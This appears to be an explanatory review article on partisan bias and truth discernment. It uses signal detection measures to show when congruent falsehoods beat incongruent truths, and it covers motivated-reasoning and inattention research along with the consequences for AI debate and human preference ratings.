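# How judges' prior beliefs and group identity affect whether true claims out-persuade false ones

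## What a truth advantage is, and what it means for a judge to have a stake

People who judge a mixture of true and false claims usually accept more of the true ones. The truth advantage is the size of that difference when conditions are otherwise equal. A judge can be a participant in an experiment, a paid rater, someone using a chatbot, or an AI model that marks another model's answers. Judges also accept claims more readily when the claims fit what they already believe or favour a group they belong to. Psychologists have studied this tendency for decades, most recently in work on misinformation. It also matters in AI development, because developers use human judgements to train and check their systems.

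A woman who supports her city's mayor might read that crime fell by a fifth during his first term, which is false, and that his office gave a contract to his brother's firm, which is true. She can't check either story. If she believes the first and dismisses the second, she gets both wrong in the direction that suits her. Gawronski, Ng and Luke describe this pattern among a politician's supporters in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, and add that his critics may do the opposite, believing false stories against him and dismissing true ones in his favour.

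A claim is congruent if it fits what the judge believes or what her group favours, and incongruent if it conflicts with either. Crossing that distinction with truth and falsehood gives four cells, which for the mayor's supporter might look like this:

| | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| True | The mayor balanced the city's budget | The mayor's office gave a contract to his brother's firm |
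| False | Crime fell by a fifth in the mayor's first term | A court convicted the mayor of fraud |

In each column, the judge's truth advantage is the rate at which she accepts true claims minus the rate at which she accepts false ones. But the case above compares claims from different columns, a false one she likes and a true one she dislikes. A judge can have a sizeable truth advantage in both columns and still accept congruent falsehoods more often than incongruent truths.

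To see this, a study has to fill all four cells. In their first experiment, Gawronski, Ng and Luke did so by showing Democrats and Republicans 60 headlines, 15 to a cell. A headline that is congruent for one party is incongruent for the other, so an oddly persuasive headline can't distort the comparison much. A study that leaves out a dimension can miss an effect. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, discuss online games that train players to resist misinformation. The games do make players accept fewer false claims, but a reanalysis found that this was because players became warier of claims in general, not better at telling true from false. The original studies also never varied whether the claims suited the players, so they can't rule out that the games made players more one-sided.

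Congruence doesn't depend on whether the judge's beliefs are correct. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who correctly believes that masks protect against COVID-19. She may still have trouble accepting the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, because it seems to conflict with her belief.

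### Priors, identities and interests

"It suits her" can mean several things, and experiments often run them together.

A prior is the probability a judge gives a claim before she hears the argument or evidence. The mayor's supporter may think it likely that crime fell in her city because she has read for years that it was falling across the country. Having priors isn't improper, since anyone who has learned anything has them and good ones improve judgement.

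Identity concerns which answer her group favours. If she and most of her friends belong to the mayor's party, the story about the contract is unwelcome to her whether or not she finds it likely.

She might also have a personal interest. If she works at city hall and her job depends on his re-election, she has a reason to hope the story is false even if she belongs to no party.

A judge has a stake when she has a reason to want one answer over another, other than its truth. Identity and personal interest both create stakes. A prior belief alone does not, and a judge's prior and her stake can favor different answers. A patient waiting for a biopsy result may think she probably has cancer while hoping she doesn't. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as being more likely to reach conclusions one wants to reach. By that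 definition, a judge who relies on her prior but has no stake in the answer is not engaging in motivated reasoning.

In practice, priors and stakes are correlated. Democrats and Republicans have different loyalties, but they also read different newspapers and know different facts. Gawronski, Ng and Luke's definition of congruence covers a person's whole network of ideological beliefs, including favourable opinions of their own party, so a large effect of congruence could come from either priors or stakes. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, argues that the standard study designs often undermine conclusions about political motives for this sort of reason. One way to separate the two is to assign people an identity at random, so that it brings no prior knowledge with it, as *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of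 Misinformation* did.

### Measuring accuracy and readiness separately

Suppose one judge accepts 93% of true claims and 31% of false ones, while another accepts 69% of true claims and 7% of false ones. The first accepts more claims of both kinds, so to compare the two we need to measure how well each tells true from false separately from how readily each says "true". Psychologists do this with signal detection theory, which developed in the study of perception, where people had to say whether a faint tone had sounded.

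In the theory, every claim gives the judge some impression of how true it is. True claims seem truer on average, but some false claims seem truer than some true ones. Plotted along a line from "seems false" to "seems true", the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for true claims further to the right. The judge picks a point on the line, called her acceptance threshold, and says "true" to any claim whose impression falls to the right of it.

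If she says "true" to a true claim, the theory counts a hit. If she says it to a false claim, that is a false alarm. Write H for the share of true claims she accepts and FA for the share of false claims she accepts. Two formulas then recover the hidden quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the judge's sensitivity, the distance between the centres of the two curves. If d′ is 0, she can't tell true from false. The second, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the point halfway between the curves. She leans towards "true" when c is negative and "false" when it is positive.

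The first judge comes from a worked example in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999). Her rates of 93% and 31% convert to z values of 1.5 and −0.5, so her d′ is 2 and her c is −0.5. The second judge's z values are 0.5 and −1.5, so her d′ is also 2, but her c is +0.5. They are equally good at telling truth from falsehood, but the second is harder to convince. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a similar finding that changing the instructions on "reasonable doubt" altered how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

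The separation is clean only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect, and testing it requires judges to rate their confidence rather than just answer true or false. If the assumption fails, d′ will change as the threshold moves, and a difference in readiness can be mistaken for a difference in skill.

### When a congruent falsehood beats an incongruent truth

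Now suppose the judge is equally sensitive to truth in both kinds of claim but has a higher threshold for incongruent claims than for congruent ones. The congruence shift, b, is the incongruent threshold minus the congruent one. It measures how much truer an incongruent claim has to seem than a congruent one before she accepts it.

Adding and subtracting the two formulas above gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Putting in the right threshold for each kind of claim yields the two rates on the diagonal:

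z(congruent falsehoods accepted) = −d′/2 − c(congruent)

z(incongruent truths accepted) = d′/2 − c(congruent) − b

The first is larger than the second exactly when b is larger than d′. The threshold for congruent claims drops out, so it makes no difference to the result whether the judge is trusting or suspicious in general. All that counts is whether the handicap she puts on incongruent claims exceeds the help that truth gives them. (If her sensitivity differs between the two kinds of claim, the average of the two values takes the place of d′.)

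For a numerical case, take d′ = 1.2 and place the two thresholds equally far on either side of the midpoint. The share of claims that the judge accepts in each cell is then:

| Congruence shift b | Congruent truths | Congruent falsehoods | Incongruent truths | Incongruent falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 38% | 62% | 18% |
| 1.6 | 92% | 58% | 42% | 8% |

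At b = 0.6 the judge is biased, but she still accepts more of the incongruent truths (62%) than of the congruent falsehoods (38%). At b = 1.6 the order reverses, and she accepts 42% of the incongruent truths and 58% of the congruent falsehoods. Her ability to tell true from false is the same in every row. Within each column of the earlier four-cell table she still prefers truth, by 34 percentage points even in the last row, so a study that compared claims only within columns would find her truth advantage smaller but intact. Shifts as large as d′ occur in real data. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) reports an average d′ of 0.52 and an average shift of 0.66 among American partisans judging political headlines.

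A judge's general wariness does affect which mistake she makes more often. If both thresholds rise by 0.5 while b stays at 0.6, she accepts only 21% of congruent falsehoods but rejects 58% of incongruent truths. Someone who checked only for gullibility would think she was a careful reader. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* lists among the field's myths the idea that gullibility to false information is the main source of inaccurate beliefs.

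What b can't reveal is why the thresholds differ. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, set out the standard formula for where an ideal judge, one who wants the best result on average, should put her threshold. Applied to true and false claims, it becomes:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(chance the claim is false ÷ chance it is true) × (cost of accepting a falsehood ÷ cost of rejecting a truth)]

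The first ratio reflects the judge's prior and the second reflects her stake. Because the two ratios are multiplied, either can produce the same threshold. The judge with d′ = 1.2 and b = 1.6 might have no stake and think, before reading anything, that a congruent claim has a 72% chance of being true and an incongruent one 28%. Or she might give every claim an even chance, but mind believing a false incongruent claim about 2.6 times as much as rejecting a true one, and the reverse for congruent claims. Both explanations predict the same answers in each of the four cells.

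The first version of this judge is behaving rationally. If congruent claims were true 72% of the time in her world, her thresholds would be right. They are wrong for an experiment in which half the claims of each kind are true, but she may have no way of knowing that she is in one. Her priors don't have to be extreme for b to exceed d′. When d′ = 1.2, odds of slightly more than two to one in favour of congruent claims and against incongruent ones are enough.

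### Two sides and one judge

In the experiments above, judges meet claims one at a time, but a judge often has to choose between two parties who contradict each other. One might say that crime fell under the mayor, and the other that it didn't. If exactly one party is right and the judge favours one of them, either the true claim is congruent and the false one incongruent, or the reverse. The second case is the diagonal comparison, a congruent falsehood against an incongruent truth.

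For a judge with no leaning, the chance of choosing correctly is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a distance on the bell curve back into a proportion. Each side leaves an impression, and the judge picks whichever seems truer. On average the true side is ahead by d′, but the gap between two independent noisy impressions is √2 times as variable as either alone, so d′ is divided by √2. Stanislaw and Todorov note that in choices of this kind, the share of correct answers is a pure measure of sensitivity only if the judge favours none of the alternatives beforehand.

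A judge with a leaning breaks that condition. Raising the threshold for a claim has the same effect on her decision as making the claim seem less true by the same amount, an equivalence that *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* notes in its analysis of how rewards sway a monkey's choices. So if she carries her congruence shift into the comparison, the congruent side gets a head start of b:

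chance of choosing the true side = Φ((d′ ± b)/√2)

The sign is plus when the truth is congruent and minus when it isn't. With d′ = 1.2 and no leaning, she chooses correctly 80% of the time. At b = 0.6, her accuracy is 90% when the truth is congruent and 66% when it isn't. At b = 1.6, the figures are 98% and 39%, the second of which is below the 50% she would get by guessing. Her accuracy when the truth isn't congruent again falls below 50% once b exceeds d′.

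Averaging her accuracy over all disputes hides most of this effect. If her leaning favors the true side in half of the disputes, her overall accuracy at b = 1.6 is still about 68%, well above chance, even though her accuracy in the disputes where it favors the false side has fallen by half.

The formula treats the two impressions as independent, although a good argument for one side usually weakens the other. Allowing for this would change the percentages, but the true side would still win more than half the time whenever d′ exceeds b. The formula also holds d′ and b fixed, which is a more serious limitation because arguments are meant to change the judge's impressions. A strong exchange might raise d′ by exposing the weaker case, or a shrewd advocate might raise b by reminding the judge whose side she is on.

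### Debate, consultancy and preference data

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Rahman and colleagues describe the hope that competition rewards honesty, because a consistent deception is harder to keep up than to expose. The format varies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), both debaters wrote three turns of at most 100 words, without seeing the other's current turn. Rahman and colleagues let the judge question the debaters between rounds. Both teams recorded what their judges believed beforehand, so we can examine how well debate works when the truth conflicts with those beliefs.

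The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for an answer the researchers assigned to it. The assigned answer is right in half the cases. The judge may question the consultant before deciding. No opponent points out what the consultant leaves unsaid, so when it argues for a congruent falsehood, only the judge can raise an objection. Carro and colleagues use consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, in which the person giving the verdict hears no opposing case.

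Preference data record which of several AI answers people rated better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these ratings to train a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Rahman and colleagues stress that the method depends on people being able to detect and correct the model's errors. The people who supply the ratings, known as the rater pool, respond to tone, length and helpfulness as well as truth. But when two answers differ mainly in that one is true and the other false, each rating is a two-sided choice of the kind described above. A rater with d′ = 1.2 and b = 1.6 would rate the false answer better in 61% of the comparisons where the truth is incongruent, and the developer could not identify those comparisons from a record of her choices alone.

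## The view that people protect the beliefs of their group

Many political psychologists think that judges hold claims that conflict with their beliefs to a higher standard mainly because they don't want those claims to be true. On their account, belonging to a party or church comes with certain beliefs, and when one of these is challenged, members look for a way to keep it, usually without noticing.

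### Wanting a conclusion and finding reasons for it

This view builds on a general theory of how wishes affect reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

Accuracy goals usually make people think harder. Experimenters create them by, for instance, telling participants that they will have to justify their judgements to others. Participants who expect this rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments, though, the warning helped only if participants heard it before they saw the evidence.

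A directional goal changes what comes to mind. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university searches her memory for past successes and feels she has reached a fair conclusion, without noticing that she could have found failures just as easily. Kunda describes experiments in which she and her colleagues persuaded some people that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The first group recalled their own introverted episodes more quickly. But the effect on self-image was limited, since extraverts in both groups still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did.

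Kunda thought this limit was general. People believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", by which she meant that they must be able to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. This gives true claims some protection, because judges need at least some support to accept a congruent falsehood, and they accept an incongruent truth if they can't find an objection to it.

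Having a personal stake in an issue can make people better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. In one line of research that Kunda reviews, students read arguments for an unwelcome policy, such as raising tuition fees. Those who expected to pay the higher fees were more persuaded by strong arguments, and less by weak ones, than those who didn't. Kunda warns against concluding that they were unbiased, because most of these studies didn't compare people with opposite wishes who read the same message. In signal detection terms, a stake might increase both a judge's sensitivity and the judge's congruence shift.

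### What a belief is worth to the person who holds it

Much of Kunda's evidence concerns beliefs about oneself. In *The Partisan Brain*, Van Bavel and Pereira extend the idea to political parties with an identity-based model of belief. They propose that people value each belief they are considering by the benefits they expect from holding it, and adopt the one they value most. Accuracy is one benefit, but a party can also offer belonging, status, certainty and a sense of being morally right. When these other benefits together outweigh accuracy, people's beliefs diverge from the facts.

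*Political Psychology in the Digital (mis)Information age* (Van Bavel, Harris and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the conflict with a fake headline from 2016 about Pope Francis endorsing Donald Trump. A Republican who saw it had reason to doubt it, because its source was unknown, but also had reason to want it to be true.

Van Bavel and Pereira cite experiments on welfare policy as evidence that party can override other convictions. When participants didn't know which party backed a policy, liberals preferred generous benefits and conservatives preferred stringent ones. When they did know, they followed their party even if its position contradicted their ideology. They may have done so out of loyalty, but Van Bavel and Pereira acknowledge that other researchers think people use a party's endorsement as a shortcut, reasoning that if their party supports a policy, it is probably a good one.

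Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that protecting a group's beliefs can be rational for the individual, and called the process identity-protective cognition. Suppose a woman lives in a town where most people doubt that humans are warming the climate. Her beliefs won't measurably change the climate, so being wrong does her almost no harm, but she may lose friends if she tells her neighbours that they are wrong. She is better off agreeing with them, even though everyone suffers if whole towns reason this way.

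The argument can be put into the threshold formula from the previous section. Write a for what being right is worth to the judge, and s for what she loses socially by accepting an incongruent claim. For simplicity, suppose she gains the same amount by accepting a congruent one. Her friends mind her accepting an incongruent claim whether or not it is true. So accepting an incongruent falsehood costs her a + s, while rejecting an incongruent truth costs her only a − s, because she keeps her friends. For congruent claims the two costs swap places. If she thinks every claim equally likely to be true or false, her congruence shift is:

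b = (2/d′) × ln[(a + s)/(a − s)]

When d′ is 1.2, b exceeds d′ once s reaches about 35% of a. She can therefore care much less about belonging than about being right, and belonging can still lead her to accept congruent falsehoods more often than incongruent truths. If s is as large as a, she does best to reject every incongruent claim, however strong the evidence for it.

In the climate example a is close to zero, so the calculation implies that evidence should have no effect on the woman. Most defenders of the view wouldn't claim that much, and Kunda's limit explains why evidence could still affect her: people can't believe something just because it benefits them, and have to find reasons for it. The argument also has a gap, because her neighbours can punish only what she says, so she could agree with them in public and keep her own opinion. Kahan's argument works only if keeping that up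 is difficult or unpleasant.

If people need reasons to protect their beliefs, those who are good at finding reasons should protect them better. In the Discover interview *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan said that goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions.

### Arguments about guns and affirmative action

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested whether people can set their opinions aside when asked. They ran two similar studies at Stony Brook University, with 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses. The students stated their views on gun control or affirmative action, then rated the strength of eight arguments, four for and four against. The arguments came from real parties and interest groups, and in pretests the two sides had received about equal ratings on average. Taber and Lodge repeatedly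 told the students to be objective and told them they would have to explain the controversy to others.

The students still rated their own side's arguments as stronger. The table gives the size of this effect, with views and ratings both on scales from 0 to 1. A value of 0.42 means that the balance of ratings was more favourable to the supporting arguments for the firmest supporter than for the firmest opponent, by 42% of the scale.

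| | All students | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third | Weakest attitudes | Strongest attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, study 1 | 0.42 | −0.23 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Gun control, study 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Affirmative action, study 2 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Gun control, study 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

On affirmative action, students who knew more about politics or felt more strongly were clearly more biased. But on gun control, strength of feeling made little difference in either study, and knowledge made no difference in the first. Each of these subgroups had only 17 to 24 students, so the individual figures are rough.

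A computer recorded how long the students spent on each argument. On average they spent a second or two longer on incongruent ones. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it was significantly larger among students with more knowledge or stronger attitudes. In the second study, students also wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. The incongruent ones prompted more thoughts, almost all critical. Taber and Lodge call this tendency to look for faults in unwelcome arguments, while accepting welcome ones with little scrutiny, disconfirmation bias.

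In a separate task, students saw a board of 16 hidden arguments, labelled by source, and chose eight to read. The most knowledgeable third chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75% of the time. Among them, opponents of stricter gun control opened on average six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

After all the students rated the same balanced set of arguments on affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third held views about 27% more extreme than before. Students who rated the two sides most evenly showed no significant shift towards more extreme views. Taber and Lodge measured views before and after, whereas Lord, Ross and Lepper's better-known 1979 study of capital punishment asked participants whether they felt their views had shifted.

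These results fit the identity view, but they don't establish it. Taber and Lodge measured the students' existing attitudes instead of assigning them, so the effect of those attitudes can't be separated from the effect of what the students had already read and heard. A student who has seen several studies suggesting that gun laws don't reduce crime has reason to find the opposite argument weak. Taber and Lodge say that it can be reasonable to give weight to a carefully formed opinion, especially when the new information comes from political opponents. They also asked students which arguments were strong, not which claims were true.

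### One film and two protests

In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed all participants the same evidence but varied the protesters' cause. Participants acted as jurors in the protesters' lawsuit against the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened people and blocked their way into a building, while the protesters said they had only argued passionately. Half the participants believed they were watching a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half believed they were watching a protest outside a military recruitment centre against the ban on openly gay people serving.

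In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan explains that the team couldn't find stock footage to suit both stories because the two kinds of protester look so different. The team instead cut the film from 90 minutes of footage of a real demonstration in Massachusetts and checked that judges and lawyers would believe either version.

The researchers sorted participants by whether they favoured hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or the needs of the community. These outlooks stand in for group loyalty. Kahan, in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, expects individualists, for example, to play down environmental dangers because accepting them would justify restrictions on business. A commenter on Hacker News quotes the article's figures for the share of each group who said the protesters had blocked pedestrians:

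| Outlook | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical and communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian and communitarian | 56% | 35% |
| Egalitarian and individualist | 76% | 45% |

Every group saw more blocking when it would tend to dislike the protesters' cause. In z values, the changes range from about 0.5 to 0.9, similar to the average congruence shift that Hubeny and colleagues found for political headlines. The comparison is rough, and nobody can calculate d′ for the film because there is no agreed right answer. "Blocking" is also vague, so two viewers could agree on where everyone stood and still disagree about whether anyone's way was blocked.

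Different ideas of what counts as blocking can't explain the results, because the same kind of person gave different answers about the same film. But another explanation based on knowledge is still possible, since egalitarians and hierarchs may have had different expectations about the two kinds of protester. Someone who has read for years about activists obstructing abortion clinics might see obstruction in an ambiguous scene outside one, without caring who wins the lawsuit.

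It is also unclear which groups matter. *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action* (Reimer, Branković and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 2,776 people judged whether protest actions, such as blocking a road, were acceptable. Participants did not consistently favour protesters of their own class, race or gender. Progressives were more lenient when they agreed with the cause. Conservatives were somewhat more lenient towards protests for abortion restrictions than towards protests against them, but judged protests for and against defunding the police equally harshly. Because participants judged what was acceptable, we can't infer what they would have seen in a film. The results still suggest that sharing a cause can matter where sharing a race or gender doesn't.

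### Loyalty or knowledge?

If people are protecting their group's beliefs, the gap in persuasiveness between claims that fit those beliefs and claims that conflict with them should grow with how attached people are to the group. The gap may also be widest among the ablest reasoners, as Kahan's experiment on numeracy and gun control seemed to show. But both patterns could also arise from differences in knowledge, because committed and able people usually know more about politics, and much of what they know comes from their own side. A better test is whether the gap remains, as this view predicts, when two judges know the same things and differ only in their loyalties.

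Most of the evidence above doesn't test that prediction. Kunda recounts that critics made this objection in the 1970s, arguing that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained by what people already believed. Van Bavel and colleagues, who favour the identity view, concede that it is often hard to separate the effects of motivated thinking from those of partisan news. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, equates motivated cognition with the influence of prior beliefs, the two explanations that need to be separated here. It also reports an analysis in which partisan motivation was the best single explanation for why people share misinformation, but people sometimes share stories they don't believe.

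Defenders of the view reply that motives still matter when researchers try to hold beliefs constant. Kunda's main example is a study in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no difference among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but weren't at risk, or among women when the article described the danger as mild. Defenders can add that loyalty also affects what people know. When students opened six arguments from their own side and two from the other, those on opposite sides would have learned different things, partly because of what they wanted to read.

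Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023), in *Identity concerns drive belief*, compared three explanations for why partisans believe political news: that it supports their values, that it matches their stereotypes, or that it lets them think well of their own party and badly of the other. As their title indicates, they favour the third. But a story that makes the other party look bad will usually match a partisan's stereotypes too.

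The caffeine study avoids that problem better than the political studies do, but it doesn't test group loyalty, because the women in it were worried about their health and no group's reputation was involved. A comparable test of loyalty would need to assign identities at random.

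## The view that people are not paying enough attention

A supporter of the mayor who believes the false story about crime may have read it too fast. If she was scrolling on her phone and the story sounded plausible, she may not have wondered where the figure came from. Her loyalty would then matter little, and she would be just as careless with a story about a mayor she had never heard of.

The psychologists Pennycook and Rand, in *Lazy, not biased* (2019), argue that people usually believe fake news because they go with a first impression, when they would have realised with a little thought that the story was unlikely. The other part of their explanation is lack of knowledge, since thought helps only if people have something to check the story against. Analytical people are more divided over climate change than others, which seems to favour the identity view, but Pennycook and Rand suggest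 this is because lay people know too little climate science for extra thought to lead them to the right answer.

### Reflective people and fake headlines

To measure how readily people think things over, Pennycook and Rand used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. (The ball costs 5 cents.)

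Kahan's view and the inattention view make opposite predictions about people who do well on this test. If Kahan is right, high scorers should believe more of the falsehoods that favour their own side, because they are better at finding reasons to believe them. If people believe falsehoods because they don't think, high scorers should believe fewer of them, whichever side they favour.

In two studies from 2017, 3,446 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated the accuracy of headlines on a four-point scale. The headlines looked like Facebook posts, with a picture and a source. The true ones came from mainstream news outlets, and fact-checkers had debunked the false ones. In the first study, each participant saw 15 true and 15 false headlines, divided equally among those favouring Democrats, Republicans and neither party. In the second, each saw 12 true and 12 false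 headlines, all partisan. A headline counted as congruent if it favoured the party of the candidate the participant preferred, Clinton or Trump.

Pennycook and Rand also calculated each participant's discernment, meaning how much more accurate they thought the true headlines were than the false ones. This measure is similar to d′. The table gives its correlations with scores on the reflection test.

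| | Belief in congruent falsehoods | Discernment, congruent | Discernment, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters, study 1 | −0.25 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Trump supporters, study 1 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Clinton supporters, study 2 | −0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Trump supporters, study 2 | −0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

High scorers believed fewer congruent falsehoods in three of the four groups and did not believe more in the fourth, where the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. They were also better at telling true headlines from false ones, for both congruent and incongruent headlines. The correlations are modest, but they held when Pennycook and Rand controlled for age, gender, education and conservatism. In the first study, the overall correlation also held when they excluded headlines that participants had seen before.

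A further analysis examined each headline separately. High scorers were more sceptical than low scorers of implausible headlines and more trusting of plausible ones. This pattern was very strong (correlations of about 0.8). A headline's partisanship made no significant difference. So reflective people seem to have compared each story with what they knew of the world. That works for fake news because most of it is far-fetched, but it would work less well against a falsehood designed to be plausible, which a capable AI system arguing for the wrong answer would produce.

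The link between reflection and discernment also appears outside American politics. Arechar, Allen and colleagues tested 34,286 people in 16 countries on claims about COVID-19, and in every country the more analytical participants were better at telling true from false. These are correlations, though, and more analytical participants may also be better informed. Experiments that manipulate how people think provide better evidence of causation. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* compared instructions to rely on reason with instructions to rely on emotion, and found no significant evidence that their effect depended on whether headlines matched participants' politics.

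### Good discernment and strong bias in the same data

Participants, reflective or not, were better at telling true from false among congruent headlines than among incongruent ones, by 0.32 standard deviations in the first study and 0.18 in the second. Pennycook and Rand consider this the finding most damaging to the identity view. If people wanted to believe good news about their own side, they should have accepted false stories in its favour nearly as readily as true ones, and their discernment should have been worse among congruent headlines. According to an article from MIT Sloan, where Rand works, the problem is easier to remedy if its cause is lazy thinking than if its cause is partisanship, which is hard to reduce.

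Pennycook and Rand's findings are some evidence against the idea that people examine unwelcome claims more closely than welcome ones, as Taber and Lodge's students did with arguments. If close examination improves accuracy, people who do this should be better at telling true claims from false ones when the claims are unwelcome, but Pennycook and Rand found that people were better at it when the claims were welcome. A defender of the idea could reply that people who look for faults in order to reject a claim will find them in true and false claims alike.

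Batailler, Brannon and colleagues raised a more serious objection in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. They reanalysed the data from both studies and calculated each participant's sensitivity (d′) and acceptance threshold separately for congruent and incongruent headlines. Like Pennycook and Rand, they found that sensitivity was higher among reflective participants and for congruent headlines. But participants also had a clearly lower threshold for congruent headlines, and reflection did not narrow that gap.

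Across the two studies, congruence explained about 4% of the variation in thresholds and 1% of the variation in sensitivity, while reflection explained 2.6% of the variation in sensitivity. Batailler and colleagues describe the threshold gap as close to medium-sized and the largest of the effects they compared. Gawronski and colleagues, a team that overlaps with theirs, later called it large. These percentages are probably too low, because participants saw only five or six headlines in each cell, which makes their individual scores noisy.

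The two camps used the word "bias" for different things. According to Gawronski and colleagues, Pennycook and Rand take partisan bias to mean worse discernment for congruent claims, which would be a difference in d′, while Gawronski and colleagues take it to mean the congruence shift, b. Pennycook and Rand did report the shift. They found that each side rated false stories in its own favour as more accurate than false stories favouring the other, and suggested that the two sides might have different prior beliefs about what is plausible. So the disagreement is mostly about how to interpret the shift and how much it matters.

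For the question of whether congruent falsehoods beat incongruent truths, it matters a great deal. In the fourth of Gawronski and colleagues' experiments, 289 Democrats and Republicans judged whether headlines were true. Their average d′ was 0.58 for congruent headlines and 0.55 for incongruent ones, and their average thresholds were −0.23 and 0.57, a shift of 0.80. A judge with exactly these averages would accept claims at the following rates:

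| | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| True | 70% | 38% |
| False | 48% | 20% |

This judge has almost no bias by the first definition, since she is about equally good at telling true from false among congruent and incongruent headlines. But she still believes more false congruent headlines than true incongruent ones.

Gawronski and colleagues also tested whether d′ or b better predicts who believes falsehoods. They calculated both measures from each participant's answers to half of the headlines and used them to predict the participant's answers to the other half. Across their four experiments, b predicted belief in congruent falsehoods much better, with standardised coefficients of about 0.4, against less than 0.1 for d′. The comparison somewhat favours b, because a person's b goes up whenever she accepts more congruent claims of any kind, true or false. But the result still counts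 against the conclusion that lazy thinking matters more than bias.

The advantage for congruent headlines is also less reliable than the shift. Gawronski and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity in their first experiment. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, which used a politically balanced set of headlines, found a small difference in the other direction. The Democrats' lead over the Republicans was greater on headlines that favoured Republicans, so the two parties together did slightly better on incongruent headlines. The direction of the difference probably depends on the choice of headlines.

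### Reminders about accuracy

People often share stories they would recognise as false if they thought about it. In their first experiment, Gawronski and colleagues asked some participants whether headlines were true and others whether they would share them. The first group could tell true from false fairly well, but the second group's choices were almost unrelated to whether the headlines were true.

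Pennycook and Rand's *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* proposes that people share false stories because they forget to consider accuracy. They may instead know a story is false and share it anyway, perhaps to cause trouble. A reminder about accuracy should change the behaviour of people who forgot but have little effect on those who already knew. In a typical experiment, some participants first rate the accuracy of one non-political headline, sometimes under the pretence of helping to prepare another study. All participants then say which of a series of other headlines they would share. Those who get the accuracy prompt share relatively fewer false headlines than those who don't.

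Other researchers doubted that the effect was reliable. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, a replication of an experiment with COVID-19 headlines, found no effect among its first 701 participants. A small effect appeared after the team added another 882.

The dispute then turned to whether prompts work for American conservatives. Pennycook and Rand's group had pooled its own experiments in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* and found that the effect of prompts did not differ significantly by ideology, although conservatives' sharing was less discerning to begin with. In 2022 a group that included Sander van der Linden and Jay Van Bavel, who favours the identity view, wrote to the journal *Psychological Science* that prompts had "little to no effect" on conservatives. If so, prompts would be of limited use, and inattention would poorly explain what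 conservatives share.

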